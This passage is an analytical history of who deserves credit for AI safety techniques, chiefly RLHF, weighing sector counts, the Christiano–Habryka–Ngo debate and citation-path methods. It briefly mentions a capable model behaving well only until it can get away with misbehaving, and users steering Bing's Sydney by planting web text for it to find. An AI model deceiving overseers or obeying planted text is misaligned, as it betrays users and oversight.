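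Frontier labs had at least one author on 36.3 percent of the 465 contributions with a known affiliation, but on 52.0 percent of the 98 most cited, after adjusting for age. Only 7.3 percent of the scored work in that highly cited group needed a frontier model, so access to such models can't explain most of the labs' lead. Better-known authors, more computing power and more staff are other possible reasons. The affiliation rule also favors labs, because it counts a paper in full even if only one of its ten authors is from a lab. The equal split used in the event tables would give labs less credit.

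The scores are not very reliable. The writer scored only ten contributions by hand and gave five the same score as the model. The other five scores differed by one point, and none of these disagreements involved a 4, so this check hardly tests the 2.7 percent figure. A second check, on a sample of 100, is more reassuring. Rewording the scoring instructions to favour each side of the argument in turn never raised the share of 4s above 5 percent.

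Unpublished work is a bigger problem, because research that needs a frontier model is most likely to happen inside the companies that own one, and they do not publish all of it. So although the 2.7 percent figure is good evidence about the public literature, it is weak evidence about what the companies' safety teams work on.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

In 2020 many effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, favoured AI safety partly because they thought few people worked on it. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that they were overlooking academics in neighbouring fields. He estimated that these academics contributed at least on the same order as the effective-altruist safety community.

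Leech's groups do not match the sectors in the tables. His "community" group included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI as well as non-profits and independent researchers. It also included some university research, perhaps a third of its work, which he left out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice.

He started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated what share of their work was relevant:

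$$\text{relevant share} = C \times CS \times SL + S \times SL$$

Here C is the share of academic AI research that improves capabilities, and S is the share that deals with the safety of present systems. CS is the part of capability research that also helps with present safety. SL is the part of present safety research that will help with far more capable systems. Leech then counted academic work as 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at the problem.

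Suppose, for illustration, that C is 80 percent, S and CS are 5 percent each, and SL is 10 percent. The relevant share is then 0.9 percent, or 810 of 90,000 academics, which the discount reduces to the equivalent of 162 dedicated researchers. That would be many compared with the safety community of the time. Leech counted 94 people who had posted on its main research forum since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked on the subject full time. But if SL is 1 percent, the result is only 16 researchers. Nobody knew what SL was, and Leech wrote that he had little confidence in the particular estimates.

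Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of amplification, replied that he gave Leech perhaps a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment probably needed people who focused on it, and that research with other aims would rarely help with the core problems. He guessed that the safety community had done about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. He also pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, but considered two that the safety community made in a single year more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across, and that he had used a headcount because it was easy, though weighting by value would be better.

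Another reader objected that the same argument would lead to the odd conclusion that animal welfare gets plenty of attention, because many academics study animals. A third suspected that researchers who were not thinking about the long-term problem might produce 10 percent less useful work, or 98 percent less.

The event tables partly support Leech. Inverse reinforcement learning, TAMER and a 2014 method for learning rewards by asking questions were on his list and also appear in the trace of human feedback. Of the 36 academic events, 25.5 had no alignment motive. But the tables can't settle his dispute with Shlegeris, because they weight every event equally and leave out research that led nowhere, which Leech tried to account for with his discount.

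### How many people work in each sector

A list on the Effective Altruism Forum put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 600 in 2025, compared with an estimated 300 in 2022. Sorted by the sectors used here, its entries include roughly 340 people at non-profits, start-ups and small groups, 180 at universities and public institutes, and 90 at four AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute accounts for 50 of the 180.

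These figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and they are probably too low. Readers objected that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked too small. An academic added that many university researchers work on safety without calling it that or joining a safety organisation. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought the people in safety roles might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson meant to show how few there are, but a full flight would still hold a few hundred people, well above 90.

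On these figures, independent groups have more than half of the people but only a seventh of the events. This is partly because nearly all of those people work for organisations founded in 2021 or later, after the founding ideas behind most of the techniques had appeared. Many of these organisations also do other work, such as training newcomers or testing models for dangerous abilities. The difference is therefore poor evidence that independent researchers are less productive.

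### Have universities lost their place?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on an AI news site, argues that safety research has moved out of universities and into companies and non-profits. The events fit this description. Universities account for 20.5 of the 27 events up to 2017, but only 15.5 of the 57 since then. Labs account for 30.1 of those 57 and independents for 11.4. The choice of endpoints exaggerates the shift somewhat, because the latest events are closest to techniques that companies already use.

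Transformer gives several reasons for the move. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors, and outsiders cannot look inside the best models. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Access may be a weaker reason than researchers believe. Only a small share of published work needed a frontier model, and some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

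Higher pay in industry draws AI researchers of every kind away from universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States and found that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. By 2019, 68 percent of the researchers worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. Those who left universities for good published 65 percent fewer papers a year after leaving. If safety researchers also publish less after they move, any count based on published work, including the event tables, understates the work they do in industry.

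Companies also restrict what their researchers publish. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the non-profit safety research that the article discusses.

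Academics kept moving to AI companies in 2026. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the most prestigious award in mathematics in July and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Some academics have argued against the trend. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) called on universities to continue open science as companies become less open. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier warned that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent probes, urged researchers who put safety first to leave frontier companies.

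Universities still do this research, though. Conference papers on safety have increased about a hundredfold since 2019, and interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that the subject was a "super, super hot topic" among students. Academia's share of the new techniques has fallen even though its output has grown, because companies and non-profits have grown too.

Universities may be losing more ground in training researchers, a contribution the event tables leave out. People who want to work on AI safety now often go through fellowships outside universities. These programs expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows to finish in 2026. Applications to MATS, one of the best known, rose about twentyfold in three years.

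## Whether RLHF would have appeared anyway

The event tables list who contributed to each technique, but not how much difference each contribution made. If two groups are about to publish the same idea, the tables credit the one that publishes first, even if the other would have published it a month later.

Counterfactual credit measures that difference. It is how much later a technique would have appeared without a given contribution, or in what different form. For the delay alone,

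$$\text{counterfactual credit} = T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}$$

where T_with is the date the technique appeared and T_without is the date it would have appeared if the contributors had done something else.

The preference paper appeared in June 2017, and InstructGPT followed in March 2022. If another group had published an equivalent paper a year later, in June 2018, GPT-2 would not yet have existed. Researchers could still have tried the method on it in 2019, and InstructGPT might have arrived on time. The 2017 paper would then get a year of credit for the method and roughly none for the assistant. If the delay had been five years, the equivalent paper would have reached people who already had models as large as GPT-3, and they might have needed only one more year to build an assistant, by June 2023. The 2017 paper would then get five years of credit for the method but only 15 months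 for the assistant. It counts as one event in the event table in both cases.

The delays that each contributor's absence would have caused can't be added up. Two founders who would each have given up without the other would both get credit for the whole company, while two groups that would each have succeeded alone would get no credit at all.

Several of the people involved in RLHF have argued publicly about what would have happened without them. Some also think its early arrival did harm, so they disagree about blame as well as credit.

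### Christiano's retrospective

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a capable model might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly.

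The remedies Christiano had in mind, such as amplification, also required a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong later. He built the basic version to make work on the remedies possible and to give others a reason to do it.

Christiano was sure that somebody would have built RLHF sooner or later, because the incentive would grow as language models became commercially important. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway.

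Christiano also thought that RLHF had contributed little to ChatGPT's success, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He argued that holding RLHF back would only have kept people unaware for longer, and that investment would then have risen more abruptly when they found out.

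In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is about three days. But they are estimates of his effect on AI as a whole, so he could have brought RLHF forward by years and powerful AI by only days.

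If others would soon have built RLHF, Christiano deserves little blame for speeding up AI, but also little credit for the safety research that RLHF made possible. When a reader raised this, he replied that doing things sooner is the main effect anyone has in most of science. That is fair, and an early start could have helped safety more than it helped capabilities. But it helped safety less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and by his own account he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considered this the best argument against the work's impact, because researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and studied something else in the meantime.

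### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

He also doubted that others would have built RLHF soon. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he excluded because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He didn't accept Schulman as a counterexample either. Schulman cared about safety, and Habryka thought he would have dropped RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI.

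Habryka recalled having this argument before ChatGPT existed. Christiano had reasoned that if the lack of RLHF were holding back products, people who wanted products would already be working on it, though Habryka said he might be misremembering. If his memory is right, ChatGPT is a good reason to distrust that kind of reasoning.

Christiano and Habryka were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of that, and Christiano said he could probably agree to such a figure. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AI of human-level generality by one to four weeks, while Habryka's guess was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

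### Ngo's account

*What just happened?* (Richard Ngo, August 2026) gives alignment researchers most of the responsibility for bringing RLHF to language models. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a ChatGPT-like system in 2022, and researchers who said they were motivated by alignment were deeply involved in all three. They often told themselves that somebody else would do the work if they didn't. Ngo replies that the "somebody else" was mainly another group of alignment researchers with the same excuse. He calls this a colossal failure of coordination, and the launch of ChatGPT one of the events that sped up AI the most.

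Ngo also rejects the argument that holding RLHF back would have led to a more abrupt rise later. He writes that people used the same reasoning to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on.

Despite his tone, he says he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. His main complaint is that people who set out to put safety ahead of capabilities instead put capabilities first and rationalized it, so nobody should trust them with great power.

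Ngo argues that a far-sighted person who only wanted capable AI would have done much the same work. If so, RLHF did not need an alignment motive, which supports Christiano. Ngo could answer that far-sighted people were rare, since DeepMind's leaders paid relatively little attention to GPT-2.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising very capable AI, agreed that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable, but objected that Ngo seemed to assume the benefits were close to zero. Marks also defended starting with RLHF on scientific grounds. He argued that if debate appeared to work and nobody had tried plain human feedback, researchers could not tell whether the arguments had added anything beyond the human labels.

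Another reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the companies' alignment work, had praised OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper because the researchers predicted how their method would fail under heavy training and then measured it. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing RLHF as "a reasonable bet at the time".

Ngo also made a concession about InstructGPT's win over a model more than a hundred times its size, which he had used as evidence. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, told him the result was probably inflated because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on its labellers' preferences. He first replied that this didn't change his point much, but later accepted that it could greatly reduce the figure of 100. He may have conceded too much, because Ouyang and colleagues had also tested InstructGPT with labellers who had produced none of the training data, and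 those labellers preferred it about as often. Ngo added that he was not confident about what would have happened without RLHF, only that Christiano's arguments looked suspect.

### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Two models that OpenAI released in 2022 allow a rough comparison of training with and without reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT, with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that showed real but modest differences. Other commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed. One had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive at dialogue and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was roughly on par with text-davinci-003 but more annoying.

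The comparison is weaker than it looks because text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as a different method. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time. Text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows at most what a reward model and reinforcement learning add to training on highly rated examples, not how either model compares with one that never used human ratings.

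Comparing typical answers may also miss much of RLHF's effect. One participant guessed that RLHF improves good responses modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a product. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to illustrate this when it produced some unhinged replies in February 2023. Habryka took this as evidence that supervised training alone did not produce an economically viable product.

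Ngo states as fact that Microsoft did not use RLHF for Sydney, but in the 2023 discussion the claim rested on guesses by the writer Gwern. Even if Gwern guessed right, Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF, according to one commenter. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to steer it by planting text for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with more supervised training alone, the chatbot's failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

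The best controlled evidence is still that labellers preferred the full InstructGPT to the supervised-only version in 73 percent of comparisons. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. His claim about the public reaction is more plausible, because a chatbot that loses about three comparisons in four to an RLHF-trained version could still be far better than anything most people had used. RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better and safer, but a version without it might well have caused a similar stir.

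### How soon others would have built it

By 2012, academics had trained programs on people's judgements and worked out how programs could learn from comparisons of short clips. Nobody scaled this up for another five years, but deep reinforcement learning systems could not play Atari games until 2013, so at most about four years of that delay were avoidable.

Language models had a similar bottleneck. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford of OpenAI tried a prototype on an LSTM, an older kind of network, and it did not look promising enough to scale up. The method needed better models, so an earlier start might have gained little. Ngo would reply that alignment researchers also sped up the development of better models. He quotes Geoffrey Irving recalling that the team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

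The best evidence that RLHF would have been delayed only briefly comes from Böhm and colleagues, academics none of whom worked at OpenAI. Their summarisation system appeared in 2019, in the same month as OpenAI's first paper on training language models with human feedback. But the 2017 preference paper had already been out for two years, so their system doesn't show what would have happened without it. Their work also didn't lead to a general assistant.

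Habryka's claim about other labs needs a correction, because DeepMind published Sparrow two months before ChatGPT. But Irving led that work after leaving OpenAI, so it isn't the example Habryka asked for, an RLHF team with no link to Christiano. No such team seems to have built a large assistant before ChatGPT. Google is the strongest example, because it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by early 2022 and apparently trained it without RLHF. However, few developers had a model comparable to GPT-3 before 2021, so most had much less than two and a half years to try.

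Other companies soon followed OpenAI. Meta released Llama 2, with a chat version trained by RLHF, in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had published the method and ChatGPT had shown there was demand, so Meta's speed in copying RLHF doesn't show how quickly a company would have invented it.

If OpenAI's alignment researchers had worked on something else, RLHF might plausibly have reached general assistants one to three years later. The academic work of 2019 and the commercial incentive make a much longer delay unlikely, while Google's example makes a delay of only a few months hard to believe. Nobody can test this estimate, and a reader who gives more weight to Schulman's interest in reinforcement learning could reasonably expect a shorter delay.

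### What the record can settle

Nearly all the witnesses took part in the events or have a stake in how people see them. Christiano's position is unusual because the claim that others would have built RLHF anyway reduces his credit as well as his blame. He still has a lot of credit to lose. Patel (2026) introduced him in *Paul Christiano* as the inventor of RLHF, which overlooks the academic work he built on, and mentioned that he had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano wrote his retrospective more than three years before that.

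Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI and criticises his own conduct there, which makes him more believable. But he also says he is writing his series largely to persuade talented people to do more foundational research. Habryka had spent two years arguing that RLHF would help companies sell AI, so ChatGPT's success would prove him right if RLHF caused it. Marks is defending the kind of work he does for a living. Their disagreements are still useful, because each had reason to look for mistakes in the others' accounts.

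Published papers settle a few of the claims. Academics were learning rewards from human judgements before OpenAI existed. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI improved the underlying model and added supervised training, as well as adding RLHF. The large assistants trained with RLHF and published before ChatGPT all came from teams that included current or former OpenAI staff.

Company records could probably settle two more questions. Microsoft knows how it trained Sydney, and OpenAI could compare ChatGPT with a version that had only supervised training, if it kept one. That comparison would measure the quality of the answers, but not how the public would have reacted. No records can show when somebody else would have built RLHF.

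## How the choice of method changes the credit

Universities and labs get almost equal credit in the event tables, but other ways of counting the same papers can put either side clearly ahead. RLHF is a good test case. Its two tables contain 24 events, from Thurstone's 1927 scale to Sparrow in 2022. Under the default rules, universities get credit for 13.9 of them and labs for 10.1.

### Recounting RLHF

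| Rule | Universities | Labs | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: no time limit, one vote per event, credit by employer | 13.9 | 10.1 | 58% |
| Only events in the 20 years before InstructGPT, or later | 10.9 | 10.1 | 52% |
| Only events in the five years before InstructGPT, or later | 2.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| Five-year limit, measured from each case's own endpoint | 6.3 | 9.7 | 40% |
| One vote per citation in three reference lists | 13.9 | 10.1 | 58% |
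| One vote per citation in InstructGPT's reference list | 2.0 | 6.0 | 25% |
| Half the credit by employer, half by place of training | 19.0 | 5.0 | 79% |

A twenty-year window excludes only three university events: Thurstone's scale, the Bradley–Terry formula and inverse reinforcement learning. A five-year window excludes far more, because academics did most of their work on preferences between 2009 and 2016. Only the chatbot study by Jaques and the news summaries by Böhm remain. But if the window for the first case runs back from the 2017 preference paper instead of from InstructGPT, the universities' share recovers to 40 percent.

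Weighting events by citations still requires a judgment about whose citations count, even though it sounds more objective than giving each event one vote. With worldwide totals, one famous paper can dominate the result. If each of the other 23 events had 1,000 citations, InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 would raise labs' share from 42 to 61 percent. Worldwide totals would also credit PPO for every robotics paper that uses it.

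Citations between the events are more relevant. The 2017 preference paper, the 2020 summarisation paper and InstructGPT together cite events in the two tables 24 times, and those citations happen to split between the sectors exactly as the events do. The three lists are very different, though. Academics wrote or co-wrote all ten of the listed works that the preference paper cites. InstructGPT cites none of the eleven events before the preference paper in the first table, and dates RLHF from its use on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier mentioned a "long history" of learning from people, but in that sentence they named nobody who took part in it before 2017.

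Assigning credit by place of training alone is nearly useless, because universities award the degrees and would get almost all of it. Splitting the credit for each event equally between employer and place of training gives universities 19.0 of the 24 events.

Sorting by funder adds donors, a group the sector columns leave out. OpenAI relied on donations until it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, so donors get the credit for its share of the 2016 and 2017 events, about 1.7 in all. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, pledged OpenAI $30 million in 2017. By this count, companies paid for 8.4 events, and governments, universities and their other sponsors paid for up to 13.9. The last figure is partly a guess, because companies or foundations probably supported some of the academic events.

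### Main path analysis

Another way to use citations is to look for the most travelled route through them. Hummon and Doreian (1989), in *Connectivity in a Citation Network*, called this route the main path. Each citation becomes a link from the older paper to the newer one, which is the direction in which ideas flow. For each link, they counted the pairs of papers that some route through that link connects. This works out as

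$$\text{count} = (\text{papers leading to the link's start}) \times (\text{papers its end leads to})$$

where the start and the end each count as one of the papers. In their own seven-paper example, 19 pairs of papers are connected, and the busiest link lies on routes between 10 of them. To find the main path, one starts from an early paper, follows the outgoing link with the highest count, and repeats this until there are no more links to follow.

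Hummon and Doreian tested the method on 40 milestones in the history of DNA, dated from 1820 to 1962, which the biochemist Isaac Asimov had described in a popular book. The main path included ten of them and ran from Friedrich Miescher's discovery of nucleic acid, through Watson and Crick, to Nirenberg and Matthaei's work on the genetic code. Two other ways of counting, based on the number of routes, gave the same path.

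The path leaves out Maurice Wilkins, who shared the Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick and whose X-ray methods they needed. Gregor Mendel, whose pea experiments founded genetics, isn't connected to it at all. In this network, his work leads only to a 1941 study of mutant moulds. By then geneticists presumably took his laws for granted and saw no need to cite him.

Hummon and Doreian were encouraged that the seven events with the highest scores in an earlier study were all on the path. But the earlier researchers had calculated those scores from the same citation links, so the check is partly circular. And Asimov had chosen the 40 milestones beforehand, so the study didn't test whether the method could find the important papers among thousands of ordinary ones.

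### Six papers and one missing citation

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for six papers from the RLHF trace and the eight citations between them: Akrour's work on rankings (2011), Wilson's on clips (2012), the preference paper (2017), PPO (2017), the summarisation paper (2020) and InstructGPT (2022).

| Link | Papers leading to its start | Papers its end leads to | Count | Count if the 2017 paper had not cited Wilson |
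|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour → Wilson | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Akrour → preference paper | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wilson → preference paper | 2 | 3 | 6 | none |
| PPO → summarisation paper | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PPO → InstructGPT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference paper → summarisation paper | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference paper → InstructGPT | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Summarisation paper → InstructGPT | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

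The path starts at Akrour's paper, whose highest link count is 4, compared with 2 for PPO. It goes next to Wilson's paper because that link has a count of 4, while the direct link to the preference paper has a count of 3. It then continues to the preference paper and the summarisation paper (a count of 6, against 3 for the alternative), and ends at InstructGPT. Two of the five papers are academic and three are from labs. PPO is not on the path, although OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT.

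Suppose that Christiano and colleagues had forgotten to cite Wilson. Wilson's paper then leads to no later paper, and the count for the link into it drops from 4 to 1. The main path now runs straight from Akrour to the preference paper, leaving out the closest ancestor of the 2017 method, and only one of the four papers still on it is academic. If they had left out Akrour as well, every route to InstructGPT would consist entirely of lab papers.

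The trace has a weakness here, because the summarisation paper and InstructGPT cite neither Akrour nor Wilson. All the credit universities get in this graph therefore depends on how carefully six people wrote one reference list.

### Errors that favour labs

Tracing back only from successes probably favours labs, because companies largely decide which techniques reach a product. But it can also favour universities. A trace from released products would miss debate's twelve events, and without them universities would lead by 31.0 to 29.8 across the remaining cases. So the bias is towards research that companies found useful, whoever did it. Researchers could correct for this by also tracing forwards, for example by drawing a random sample of alignment proposals from 2018 and recording what became of each. That would also show how often each sector's ideas lead nowhere, which a backward trace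 cannot do.

When a method is renamed, later researchers tend to get the credit. Activation patching has at least five names, and a search for the newest one would miss Vig's and Geiger's papers. The RLHF tables have a similar gap. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their approach to reward modelling had been developed earlier for "learning to rank", the problem of ordering search results, and they cited work on that problem going back to 1989. The tables include none of this work because they follow research on preferences in reinforcement learning. Adding the three oldest of the cited ranking papers, all from universities, would raise universities' share from 58 to 63 percent. Searching for the equation or procedure instead of the name would help close such gaps. For example, a search for losses based on the difference between two scores should find both the ranking papers and the reinforcement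 learning papers.

Crediting the employer also favours labs when people take university ideas with them. John Schulman helped develop TRPO at Berkeley and PPO at OpenAI, so each sector gets one event, although PPO built directly on TRPO. Giving half the credit to the place of training favours universities too much, because it counts a doctorate in an unrelated subject as a contribution. A better rule would give training credit only where the later work uses something the researcher developed as a student, as PPO does.

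### Errors that favour universities

Authors cite papers for many reasons besides having used them. Hummon and Doreian mentioned window dressing and politically motivated flattery. Courtesy citations tend to give universities more credit, since surveys of related work are full of academic papers. The 2017 preprint's remark about Hadfield-Menell's game was probably a courtesy citation, and the authors later cut it.

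Christiano and colleagues cited ten of the events, and the sentence around each citation shows why. They credited five with something their method used or closely resembled: Akrour's basic approach, Wilson's clip comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula, Daniel's way of choosing questions, and TRPO. They mentioned the other five as alternatives, context or motivation, and four of those were purely academic. Dropping those four, along with Thurstone's scale, which has no citation behind it, reverses the universities' lead, leaving them with 8.9 events and labs with 10.1.

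The stricter rule can also miss influence. It gives Ng and Russell's paper no credit, because the 2017 team used a different method. But that paper had made reward learning a recognised problem, and a paper can influence people by giving them a problem to work on.

Company secrecy also shifts credit towards universities, since academics usually have to publish to advance their careers. Outsiders learned the name of OpenAI's RLSlow project only in 2026, for example. *What just happened?* contains two more examples. In about 2018, Dario Amodei wrote a long document arguing for scaling up models but never released it. When Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind, he reproduced "Language Is Enough", an argument he had written at OpenAI, to persuade his new colleagues to take language models seriously. It may have mattered more to DeepMind than most published papers did. Companies could publish dated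 lists of old internal reports after a few years, but they would be tempted to leave out the embarrassing ones, so it would be better to give a historian access to the archive.

### Errors that hide independent work

Forum and blog posts, such as Christiano's post on approval-directed agents, are easy to miss. Papers sometimes cite them, and InstructGPT's reference list includes a report posted on the Alignment Forum, but an index that covers only journals and conferences would lose that link. Adding the main forums and the links between their posts would improve the index with little effort. The index would still miss the players of AI Dungeon, whose message-board posts nobody cited.

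Grants are harder to see in the tables. Cunningham's team is listed as independent, and its reliance on grants is mentioned only in the text. The donors who supported OpenAI in 2017 don't appear in the tables because a lab employed the researchers. Fellowships raise the same problem. If a programme pays for someone's first year of alignment research but their first influential paper comes out at Anthropic, the event is credited to Anthropic. Acknowledgements and public grant databases would be enough to fill in a funder column for many events, but they wouldn't show whether the grant made any difference, which is a question of counterfactual credit.

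Research that people withhold on purpose, as Janus and the ACS group reportedly did, gets no credit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made secrecy its default. Better records would solve only part of this, because credit in the tables depends on what the work led to, and these people were trying to prevent theirs from leading to anything.

A sealed record could at least establish who knew what. A researcher can publish a document's hash, a short code that is computed from the text but doesn't reveal it, and release the document years later. Anyone can then check that the document existed when the hash was published. But someone could seal a hundred guesses and open only the one that came true, so an archive would have to count every guess. Even a complete record shows only that somebody had an idea, not that keeping it secret did any good.

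### What interviews, code and drafts could correct

*Citation Analysis as a Method of Historical Research into Science* describes an earlier test of citations against a written history. Researchers drew one diagram of DNA research from Asimov's book and another from the references in the original papers. The two diagrams agreed closely, and the references also revealed gaps in Asimov's account. A similar study of RLHF would compare participants' memories with the reference lists and focus on where they differ.

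What interviews reveal depends heavily on who is interviewed. Crasnow's *Process Tracing and Narrative Science* discusses how the political scientist Elisabeth Wood studied why about a third of El Salvador's rural poor supported a dangerous insurgency. Wood conducted more than 200 interviews during and after the civil war, and compared participants with non-participants. Most public testimony about RLHF comes from its developers and their colleagues. It would be worth also asking the developers of Google's LaMDA why they apparently didn't use it, and the academics of 2012 why they didn't try larger problems.

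Wood defended her use of memories partly by arguing that people remember intense events better. That defense is weaker for the history of a technique. People at OpenAI surely remember the launch of ChatGPT, but few will remember where they first saw the formula for the loss.

Investigators also tend to find what they are looking for. Crasnow gives the example of a rock formation in north-west Scotland that geologists had explained as volcanic. There was no sign of a vent, but erosion could explain that. In the early 2000s Ken Amor noticed that the formation's glass resembled glass from a meteor crater in Bavaria, and he then looked for shocked quartz and found it. A missing citation is as easy to explain away as the missing vent, since someone who believes that labs depend on academic ideas will call it carelessness, while a believer in parallel discovery will treat it as evidence of independence.

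The best protection is to decide in advance what evidence to expect if each account is true. If Wilson's paper gave the 2017 team the idea of comparing short clips, an early design note should mention it, whereas if they found the paper while writing up, the citation should first appear in a late draft. Dated drafts could settle this quickly, if somebody kept them.

When one program depends on another, the code is stronger evidence than a citation. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of PPO from OpenAI's public code library, and their training needed it or a replacement. They also released code, but only for a small model and the simpler version of their method. More important dependencies are often private. Ngo's account of what ChatGPT inherited from WebGPT rests partly on a researcher describing ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", and only OpenAI can check the files. Tracing credit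 through code also favours labs, because they write most of the large programs. The Bradley–Terry loss, which came from two statisticians in Virginia, takes about one line of code, and that line doesn't show its origin.

These records would help most with courtesy citations, renamed ideas and people who changed jobs, because in those cases an investigator already knows whom to ask and roughly what to look for. They would help much less with abandoned proposals and withheld research, where the investigator may have no name to start from.
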